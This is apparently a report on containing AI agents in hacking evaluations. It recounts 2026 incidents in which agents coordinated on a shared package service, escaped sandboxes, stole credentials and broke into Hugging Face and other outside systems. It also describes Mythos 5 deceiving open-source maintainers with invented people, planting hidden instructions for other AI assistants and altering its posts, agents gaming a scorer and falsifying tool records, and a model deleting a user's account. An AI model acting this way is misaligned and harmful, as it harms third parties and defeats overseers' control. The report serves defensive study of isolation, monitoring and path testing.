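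The case also shows a limit of read-only credentials. In May, agents had written files to the service, and removing their permission to upload would probably have stopped that. By July they were communicating with only the permissions needed to install packages, through traces that ordinary use of the service left visible to other agents. JFrog, which makes the package software, advises customers in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can access.

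For each shared service, the laboratory has to establish what a run can change, including through ordinary use, and what other runs can observe. Giving each run its own copy of the service avoids most of this problem. Cloudflare, which offers a code-storage service for agents, recommends a separate repository for each agent or session. Its reasons are mostly practical, such as preventing accidental overwriting and making cleanup easier, but separate repositories also remove a channel between agents.

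The laboratory can let all runs read one fixed copy of a large package collection, since storing forty full copies would be wasteful. It can keep any record of the runs' requests where no run can see it, and give each run a private working area that the cluster manager deletes when the run ends. The results store can accept answers without showing a run what others have submitted. Some channels between runs would remain, because a shared service may respond more slowly when another run is using it heavily, but they should carry much less information than a shared folder.

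Isolation can also be useful within a single run. Many tasks have a scoring program with hidden tests or a reference solution, and an agent that can contact it may take the answer instead of solving the problem. Hawk lets a tester remove all network access from the scoring program's container while the agent's container stays connected. The trusted controlling program can still reach the scoring container by a separate route to calculate the score.

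### Protecting the network's own controls

Network rules set inside a sandbox cannot contain an agent that gains full control of the sandbox, because the agent can remove them. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork, only two of which operate outside the virtual machine's kernel. Those two would still work if an agent gained complete control inside the machine, so Anthropic relies mainly on them and keeps the other four small.

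One of Hawk's strictest configurations gives the virtual machine no network card. A small relay inside the machine passes each connection to a proxy outside it, which allows or blocks the connection. Code in the virtual machine never receives the real address of the site it is contacting. The agent could tamper with the relay, but this would not add a destination to the proxy's allowlist.

The restriction has to cover supporting services as well as sandboxes. OpenAI is adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from altering their network boundaries or creating new outgoing paths. In the imaginary laboratory, the package proxy must send requests to the gateway but must not be able to edit the gateway's list. The cluster manager is harder to restrict, because it creates machines and might connect a new one to an unrestricted network. Staff can limit it to approved machine types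 and networks, and reserve the authority to change those limits for a separate account.

The controls also need to fail safely. CrowdStrike's process sandbox will not start if it cannot load its configuration, since starting with an empty set of rules might leave the agent unrestricted. Hawk's strict level likewise blocks a run when one of its controls is unavailable. Both designs will sometimes stop a legitimate evaluation.

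OpenAI now plans two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. The sandbox layer can apply different rules to each run. But an agent that escapes onto the host may be able to change the rules the host enforces. A gateway on separate equipment would still block forbidden traffic, even if it could not identify which of the host's forty sandboxes had sent it. In July, OpenAI's outgoing network controls at first blocked an agent that had taken over the virtual machine beneath its sandbox.

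CrowdStrike combines a default-deny firewall on a separate network with a second allowlist applied to the agent's own process. It reports that none of its attacking agents has escaped. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from a company that sells security products. CrowdStrike also says that some of its seven layers may be inactive in a given experiment, so the absence of reported escapes doesn't show how much each layer contributes.

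The two layers should take their rules from separate files, because one mistaken entry in a shared file would open both. Even when the rules are correct, both layers have the same gap, because they deliberately allow the traffic that a live package proxy needs. In July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent, which then got out through the package service.

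## How agents under test at OpenAI reached Hugging Face

Agents had been misusing OpenAI's package service for two months when that agent got out on 9 July 2026. They had left each other messages in the service, used it to reach the internet and taken administrator control of it. OpenAI had already rebuilt it once. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report, published in August. Hugging Face published its own findings, and two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour together. Times are in UTC.

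### The intended design

OpenAI gave each run its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. In its first public statement on the break-in, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated", with network access only for installing packages through an internal service. But that service was connected to the internet, which gave every sandbox that could use it an indirect path to the internet.

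OpenAI wanted its network controls to prevent unauthorised outgoing traffic, keep agents away from prohibited destinations and make each model's network activity traceable. Many workloads shared one credential, which made their activity harder to trace.

This design was a defensible compromise for ordinary programming tasks, but it was much riskier for a hacking evaluation like ExploitGym, because the package service was a large piece of software that all the agents could reach and attack.

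### Notes, a way out and administrator rights

On 8 May, an agent in a training run was trying to complete a spreadsheet from documents stored online, but it could not open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended to set an impossible task. The agent tried to make the package service fetch the documents. The attempt failed but left a file in the service. On 12 May, another agent needed a file from a protein database and left a note in the service to ask whether any other agent had it. On 13 May, more agents began to find such notes and add their own.

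There was no barrier between these agents' runs. Download-only credentials, or a separate copy of the service for each run, would probably have prevented this first message board.

By 26 May, agents had escaped to the internet by exploiting a flaw in the package service, relying partly on what others had posted. On the same day, other agents got out through OpenAI's web cache. They used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online to create a repository on the site, then set up a relay there for further traffic. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this episode to the July break-in. Central control of the cache gave only partial protection, because the cache was meant to supply web content but also passed on requests that created a repository on Hugging Face.

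Agents in an ExploitGym evaluation used a flaw in the package service to gain administrator rights over it on 26 June. OpenAI had applied least privilege to some extent, since the shared credential was meant for ordinary use. Over the next eight days the agents created their own accounts, ran commands on the service and used the message board to share what they had learned. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The volume of the agents' activity brought the service down late on 4 July, and the people restoring it found the unauthorised accounts.

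### The rebuild

On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy came online at 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI blocked the parts of the service that had the known flaw, stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's developer. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

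METR's records of the new runs begin at about 21:00 that evening. About three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached an outside website. The rebuilt service had come online 47 hours earlier, and the agents had found another flaw in it.

OpenAI had repaired the flaw without removing the path. Sandboxes could still connect to the package service, which could still connect to the internet, and the only barrier between the sandboxes and the internet was software with other flaws. Willison (2026) noted later in July that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Not all eight necessarily led to the internet, but fixing one clearly left others that the agents could use. Removing a path also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, which repairing a known flaw does not.

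Withdrawing the shared credential was also less effective than it might have been, because parts of the rebuilt service responded to sandboxes that presented no credential. In zero trust terms, the service still granted some access based on network location.

On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. These early results could have made the repair look successful, but other attempts might still have worked, and an agent with days to spend on a task can try many.

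The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders of the response didn't know the board existed, although an internal team had seen some of the activity in late May. The rebuild also couldn't undo what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained its internal research model while agents had the first board and unintended internet access. On 8 July, agents running that model found a new way to leave messages that didn't require permission to upload files.

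OpenAI could have removed the path by giving the evaluation a fixed offline set of packages, or by cutting off the package service's internet connection. With either change, another flaw in the service would not have given agents internet access, but some tasks would have lacked packages they needed. Agents might still have taken over the service and used it to communicate, and the web cache would have had to be dealt with separately. After the July break-in, OpenAI removed the service from this research environment.

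### The refused connection

On 9 July, an agent working on an ExploitGym task gained full control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox. Later that night, a second agent independently did the same. It then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outgoing network controls blocked it. Defence in depth worked at first, because this barrier held after the sandbox had failed. The agent then bypassed the network controls by exploiting the package service, whose traffic they had to allow.

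Agents had reached the internet on 8 July, a day before either of these two took over a virtual machine, so stronger isolation between the sandbox and its host wouldn't have closed the route through the package service, though it would have been worthwhile for other reasons.

Agents also tampered with what the service supplied, which was again possible because runs were not separated from each other. From 9 July, one run replaced the stored copy of a trusted software image (a ready-made set of files for starting a test machine) with a version that agents controlled. If OpenAI's system had created or restarted the relevant machine, the replacement could have loaded automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

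### A base on someone else's computer

The package service was an awkward way to use the internet, and the agents soon found a better one. On the morning of 9 July, they took over an application hosted on the cloud computing platform Modal. A Modal customer was running it for CyberGym, a hacking evaluation closely related to ExploitGym. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said the application let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agents gained full control inside the customer's container, but they did not get through Modal's isolation to the rest of its platform.

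From then on, the agents could use a computer outside OpenAI to launch attacks and relay traffic. OpenAI's network controls could not block what that computer did, although they might still have cut the agents off from it if the package service had been closed.

According to OpenAI, agents used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the incident. The agents used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They didn't need to exploit a new vulnerability to log in, because the owners had left the credentials in public and nobody had revoked them.

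### Inside Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the site. It confirmed that they allowed writing as well as reading, and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents used this access to attack the system that processes uploaded datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, before the company knew whose model was responsible, describes this as where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". These platforms have to open strangers' files to display them.

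The table follows the boundaries that the agents met there. A worker is a running copy of the software that processes the datasets.

| Boundary | What the agents did | State of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts | Acted as users whose credentials were public | Missing: the exposed credentials still worked |
| Dataset processing | Uploaded files that made workers disclose production credentials and, later, run the agents' commands | Partial: dedicated workers did the processing, but they had access to valuable credentials |
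| The wider cluster | Took full control of at least one production machine and gained administrator-level access elsewhere | Partial: one agent's credentials could read its own machine's details but not the cluster's stored secrets |
| Private network | Used a stolen key to connect their outside base, then copied private code | Partial: the network kept strangers away from the code, but the key let the base in |
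| Source code | Proposed a change that set off an automatic test, which ran their code | Partial: the change never reached a release, but the test still ran |

The private network had the weakness that zero trust is meant to address. Hugging Face protected its code repositories partly by checking where a connection came from, and the agents stole a credential that let them connect from the right place. They also had a key to the repositories, so checking identity at each repository wouldn't have been enough unless the check had also covered the computer making the request.

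The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on a single worker to having administrator or host-level access across several clusters. Along the way, they collected credentials for databases, cloud storage and the company's internal messaging.

The customer data they took was limited by comparison. Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 reconstructed actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content it reports them reading was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Given the credentials the agents held, this was probably due more to what they were looking for than to the remaining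 barriers.

It is also unclear how much defenders did to end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same time, and by early that day all the attack's main coordinators had stopped. METR could not establish why. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Back to OpenAI's own systems

On 13 July, agents exploited another flaw in the rebuilt package service and stole the key it used to sign administrators' credentials. They left the key in a part of the service that other runs could read without a credential. Agents running a different research model found it on 19 July and made themselves administrators again.

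On the same day, agents used a recently published flaw in an operating-system kernel to take over the machine running one copy of the package service. They then moved laterally and gained administrator access to the research cluster that the machine belonged to. They used credentials they found to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also created new connections from the internet into OpenAI's cloud, which may have exposed some internal systems.

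Several protections were missing at this stage. The kernel flaw was public, so an update might have fixed it. Taking over a machine that served untrusted sandboxes should not have given access to a whole cluster's credentials, and those credentials should not have allowed anyone to open new routes through the network boundary. Monitoring did work that day, and its alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation.

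OpenAI says these events did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in or affect customer data. But they show how much an agent could gain by controlling the package service, even without using it to reach the internet.

OpenAI connected the two investigations on 20 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

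### The outside inquiry and its limits

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

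Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and the investigators found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never appeared on the board. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran the internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model.

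The board let agents divide up the work as well as share their findings. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help others. Several agents apparently crashed their own runs this way, and the rest learned which methods to avoid.

METR's inquiry covered only part of the incident. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records METR read came from the week beginning 7 July. The scope excluded the notes in May, the takeover of the research cluster, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so its findings can't be used to check OpenAI's account of the rebuild.

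The evidence also had problems. METR estimates that its roughly 1,300 transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during that week. About 7% of the transcripts include tool records that agents had falsified, although every case METR found was a small test. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on analysis by AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR caught several errors in this analysis and could not rule out that the agents doing it had deliberately misled it.

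### Barriers and motives

The evidence about the barriers is stronger than the evidence about the agents' motives. The evidence about the barriers consists mostly of records of connections, credentials and changes to systems, and the two companies' records match at important points. The credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files were ones Hugging Face had already identified as stolen, and Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package service.

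However, the companies' accounts are not fully independent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page technical account. The public depends mainly on OpenAI for information about events inside the company, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. OpenAI's description has also changed. In July, it said that the models had moved through its research environment until they reached a machine with internet access, whereas the August report says they got out through the package service itself.

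The conclusions about missing barriers don't depend on why the agents acted. Two agents with harmless purposes had already exposed the weakness in May, when one looking for a protein file and another trying to fill in a spreadsheet both turned to the package service that agents later used in the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of what is known about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes as it works. Hugging Face had to infer the purpose from its side of the attack, and concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI gave the same explanation in its first statement. METR, which had access to the reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

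Agents on the board had found a way to work out the secret flags without solving their tasks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They hoped material on Hugging Face would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved the score of an agent that already had its flag.

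METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that about 60 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI system produced these figures, and METR did not have time to inspect them closely. METR also considers the two motives hard to separate, because a record of an earlier attempt could reveal both a solution and how the scorer had judged it.

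Unsolvable tasks seem to have played a large part in the agents' behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they spent longer reasoning. It attributes the behaviour partly to training, which had sometimes rewarded models for getting answers in unintended ways. METR did not investigate that explanation, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

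The reasoning METR read contains little sign that the agents wanted to leave the sandbox for its own sake. They treated internet access and stolen credentials as ways to get a passing score, or as something useful to the other agents. The incident is therefore weak evidence of a general drive to escape, but that offers defenders little reassurance, because the agents got just as far as they would have with such a drive.

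The agents understood their instructions. ExploitGym told them to use only the specified weakness in the target software, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few showed some restraint. One agent proposed emailing a researcher for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. The instructions had some influence on what the agents wrote, but restrained them so little that a laboratory should not count such instructions as one of its barriers.

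## Incidents in which the way out was already open

Anthropic's models had instructions too, but these included the false statement that the models had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, so the models could attack third parties without first breaking through any barrier.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. On 30 July it reported that agents had broken into the systems of three outside organisations in six of those runs, four of which attacked the same company. That rate, about 1 in 23,500, doesn't measure how often a model will misuse an open connection, because most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations have none.

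Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed an incident. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic staff found more runs with internet access, including one from January 2026 that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

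| Model | Runs | Route to the internet | Response to signs that the targets were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | Through the evaluation's target machines | Almost always treated them as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Directly from its own container | Recognised a real company and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | With credentials it found in the task | Considered the possibility, then decided the internet was simulated |
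| Internal research model | 1 | Through the evaluation's target machines | Decided the internet was a replica, later recognised a real company and stopped |

Only Opus 4.7 had a direct connection to the internet. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 used a transitive path through the machines they were supposed to attack. A test for a direct connection from the agent's own machine would have missed this path.

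Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. It exploited weaknesses in the company's systems, took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of user data. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account. When Anthropic replayed parts of the attack and questioned the model, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model always conceded that it had none.

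**Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public collection, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package was available for less than an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the security company's live database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, and when the scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

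When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of the same results.

The research model lost its target when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 possible targets, broke into one company's systems, and stopped after recognising that the company was real. In July, Anthropic cited the model's stopping as a reason for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original outcome may have been luck.

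The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for giving up failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's evaluation software, and the model tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it looked elsewhere, gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model reached its text limit.

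In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that everything they encountered was simulated. It now attributes them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. It says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. The change matters a great deal for judging the models but little for containment. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and that is true under either explanation.

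### The same fault at OpenAI and Meta

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the case on 4 August in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. As in the Opus 4.7 runs, the instructions ruled out internet access and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The model mistook the real website for part of the exercise, appeared to exploit a basic weakness, and used credentials it found to operate the site. At the time of disclosure, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

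Meta disclosed a case involving its Muse Spark 1.1 model on 5 August, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Cyber Daily quotes Meta's statement that the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", much as other companies' models had. Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service during testing*, reports that Meta attributed the internet access to its evaluation partner. Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed, and that the model had not escaped a sandbox.

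### An open connection at AISI

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, it was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. It stopped the evaluation after its general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data. AISI later identified 19 unsanctioned actions, all on the live internet, in ten of the runs.

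Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that went beyond the test, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no such actions in the 44 runs of the other five models.

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one long effort. It mistook an unrelated open-source project for part of the exercise and tried to get malicious code into it. To win approval, the agent sent deceptive messages to the project's maintainers and invented people to vouch for the change. It also left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and altered its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

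The agents did not break out of the virtual machines that separated them from AISI's own systems. Every harmful action went through the internet connection that AISI had allowed. Willison was surprised that the institute had run the agents "without any form of network sandboxing at all", and considered the attacks unsurprising given that. His description is fair for outbound internet traffic.

Other people's precautions limited the damage. A maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly gained access to. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm as a result, but acknowledged that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

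The open connection also undermined the separation between runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. A fresh sandbox for each run could not have prevented this, because the material was on a public website. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove it.

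### An instruction in place of a barrier

Anthropic told the models in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a prompt cannot block connections. If the network around both the agents and their targets had blocked all outgoing traffic, the statement would have been true, and the models' beliefs about it would not have mattered. Stronger separation between the sandbox and its host would have made no difference. A separate certificate for each run might have helped trace the activity afterwards, but it would not have prevented the attacks, because the agents were attacking strangers' computers, where the laboratory had no enforcement point to check the certificate.

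Least privilege would have helped in the Mythos 5 case. The credentials the model found in the task gave it access to the real internet, when they should have worked only inside the simulated company.

The untrue statement may have done more harm than saying nothing, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the game. Anthropic thought the models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. AISI's experience is a reason to doubt this. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits. It did not explain how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. A mistake in some of the prompts also made the task appear impossible without going out of scope, but agents misbehaved in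 some runs with the correct instructions.

Anthropic later tested how well an instruction restrains a model by replaying Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and inserting a reminder to leave alone everything not named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and 40% of the time when it had taken three. The original run had nearly 1,900 actions, so an instruction given at the beginning would have been very far back by the end.

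In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI simulated the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. Long-running agents periodically replace their earlier work with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary before letting the model continue. They made 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, but the model still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model refrained from attacking in 22 of 25 samples. They note that such an instruction would usually come in a prompt rather than a summary, which may make a difference, but a firewall that let through 3 of 25 forbidden connections would be considered unreliable.

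Opus 4.7 responded much better to being told that it lacked permission. In Anthropic's replays, it took some action against the real company about 69% of the time. A notice from the company's own system that access was forbidden reduced this to about 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. Evidence that the company was real had almost no effect. Instructions that restrain one model can therefore fail with another, and a laboratory evaluating a new model doesn't yet know whether they will work.

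Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking tasks to see whether they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. The improvement in Anthropic's later models is hard to interpret, because those models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate is also uncertain.

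The reasons the models gave for not completing an attack are more useful to a defender. Opus 5 and several others mainly reasoned that it would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, such as not being able to create an account. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that these three might attack more often if attacks were easier. A blocked connection can stop such models when an instruction might not.

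In a study of the message board at OpenAI, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) put 70 agents in separate containers on an offline network and tested the decision that began the July incident. A rule against using shared services also failed here, so the paper concludes that builders should keep those services out of the sandbox.

Telling the models how to end a broken task might have helped a good deal, provided that the command worked. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it. The model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had already tried to give up before it attacked an outsider. A working exit command would not have closed the path to the internet, but it might have spared the victims in two of the four incidents.

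### Trust in a contractor's set-up

One fault in Irregular's environment exposed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to the internet. This was a common-cause failure, and the coupling factor was the contractor the three companies shared. Trusting that an environment is isolated because a familiar supplier provided it is similar to accepting a request because it comes from a familiar network, a mistake that zero trust is meant to prevent.

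Outside evaluators are still worth using. Anthropic values them because they provide an independent assessment and more varied environments than it could build alone. But it acknowledges that both companies could have checked every internet path before the evaluations began. Such checks are the most direct application of zero trust here, because they replace the developer's trust in the contractor with evidence.

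Defence in depth would have added a second block on outgoing traffic, under the developer's control. A block around the agent's own container would have stopped the Opus 4.7 runs but not the research model, which had to contact its target machines to do the task and reached the internet through them. The second block would therefore have to surround the targets as well, even if they run on the contractor's computers, and the developer should not copy its rules from the contractor.

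Using reserved internet names for the fictional targets would have added another layer of defence with little effort. Nobody can register these names, which include any ending in ".test", for a real website. Using one would probably have prevented the mistaken identity in the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI cases. It would not have helped in the Mythos 5 case, where the package reached companies the model had no information about, or in the case of the research model, which searched for other targets after losing its own.

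None of this shifts responsibility to the contractor. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it were responsible. The letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office likewise questions Meta's sandboxing, its detection of unusual behaviour and its authorisation of reduced safeguards.

### A permission that outlived its reasons

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The containment could therefore become inadequate without any mistake in its configuration.

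Laboratories usually apply zero trust's expiry dates to credentials, but they could also apply them to evaluation designs. If AISI's permission had expired whenever a new model arrived, someone would have had to decide whether Mythos 5 in particular should have open access with its classifiers off. That person might still have approved it, since AISI says it did not anticipate that the agents would act against real people.

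Restricting the connection would have been more dependable than making a better prediction. Limiting the agents to reading and downloading would have stopped them from opening accounts, submitting code and leaving messages on GitHub, where the main attack took place. The test would have been somewhat less realistic, because human attackers can do all these things, but the agents didn't need to do them to complete the task. An allowlist of sites would not have been enough, because an agent might also have a good reason to download tools from GitHub.

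Several other protections would have done little. The virtual machines were already working, and an identity check would have approved the agents because they had permission to use the internet. An alert for every connection outside the cyber range would have gone off each time an agent downloaded a tool, so it would have been useful only after AISI had narrowed the agents' internet access.

AISI already had finer network controls in all its evaluations except its cyber ranges, where it gave agents hacking tasks and switched off the filters meant to block attacks.

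## Checking the barriers and noticing when they fail

AISI knew that its agents could use the internet, while Anthropic and Irregular believed for months that theirs could not. Neither AISI nor Anthropic had live monitoring that would have caught an agent attacking a stranger. A laboratory therefore has to confirm, before and during a test, that each barrier works, so that it can find an open path before an agent does. It also has to detect and stop any activity that gets past a barrier, because checks can miss open paths.

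### Testing every path before a run

Anthropic lists measures that would have revealed its problem sooner, starting with careful validation of every internet path. The most direct method is to try the connections. In the imaginary laboratory, a small test program runs where the agent's code will run, with the same credentials, and tries to contact each of the other four parts. Staff then repeat the test from the package proxy, the results store, the cluster manager and the gateway. Of the twenty possible connections, six should work and fourteen should fail. The six are worth testing too, because if staff tested only the other fourteen, a broken test program that could not connect to anything would make the laboratory look sealed.

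These tests cover one connection at a time, so they can miss transitive paths. To find these, the laboratory can put its own computer on the public internet, at an address that is not on any allowlist. The test program then tries to reach that computer through every service the sandbox is allowed to use, for instance by asking the package proxy to fetch a file from it. If a request arrives, a path exists, even if nobody knows the route yet. In a hacking evaluation, the laboratory also has to run the test from the target machines, because two of Anthropic's models reached the internet through such machines.

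If even one attempt in a path test gets through, that proves a path exists. If none do, the test proves only that those particular attempts failed, as the first ones did at OpenAI's rebuilt package service. Path tests are good at finding misconfigurations like the one in Irregular's environment, but poor at finding flaws that an attacker would first have to discover.

### Attacking the laboratory's own rules

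Someone has to attack the barriers to find undiscovered flaws. Engineers first write down invariants, which are rules that should always hold. Two for the imaginary laboratory would be "no sandbox can create a machine" and "no run can read another run's answer". OpenAI recommends that organisations have AI agents continually try to break their invariants, and it is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. Its existing security teams are making the first assessments, and it plans to make the testing more autonomous.

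The testing has to be continual because environments change. OpenAI observes that gaps often come from simple mistakes, from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from someone who changes a system without realising that it matters for security. Suppose one engineer in the imaginary laboratory sets up the results store to email staff when a run finishes. Weeks later, another engineer adds the name of the answer file, which the agent chooses, to the email. The agent can now put text into a message that leaves the laboratory, though neither engineer intended this.

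Staff should repeat the tests after any change to the network rules, the software or the shared services, and whenever they introduce a new model. An earlier agent's failure to break a rule is weak evidence that an agent better at finding flaws would also fail.

An agent skilled enough to test the barriers properly might also get through them. The laboratory can let it attack a copy of the environment that has no real credentials or outside connection. But the copy may differ from the original in a detail that matters, so the simpler path tests still have to run in the real environment.

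Barriers can also fail in the middle of a run. OpenAI is adding automated probers, which regularly test whether its controls are working, and tripwires based on deception. In the imaginary laboratory, a prober could try to contact the outside computer every ten minutes, so staff would know within about ten minutes if an engineer opened the gateway by mistake. A tripwire might be a fake administrator key stored where no task requires an agent to look. Tripwires suit hacking evaluations because any use of the key is a reason to stop the run, so staff don't have to decide whether a command looks suspicious. The key has to be clearly outside the task's permitted targets, or an agent could reasonably take it for part of the exercise.

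### Stating what a containment claim covers

"The sandbox is isolated" is hard to test because it doesn't specify what the agent has or what it might try. Siddik proposes that each evaluation come with a containment claim specific to its configuration. The claim would state the agent's tools and privileges, the egress paths, the threat model (the abilities and behaviour the defender assumes) and a measured or justified bound on escape. A claim for a hacking evaluation in the imaginary laboratory might read as follows.

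| Part of the claim | Statement |
|---|---|
| Configuration | One virtual machine per run, each on its own host, with all software versions recorded |
| Tools | Command line and Python, with no browser and no search tool run by the model's provider |
| Privileges | Read one task, add one answer, download from a fixed copy of the packages |
| Egress | None, direct or transitive; staff tested this from the sandbox and the targets that morning |
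| Threat model | An agent that controls its virtual machine and can find new flaws in the package server |
| Bound on escape | Below 1 run in 1,000, based on 3,000 attack runs without an escape |

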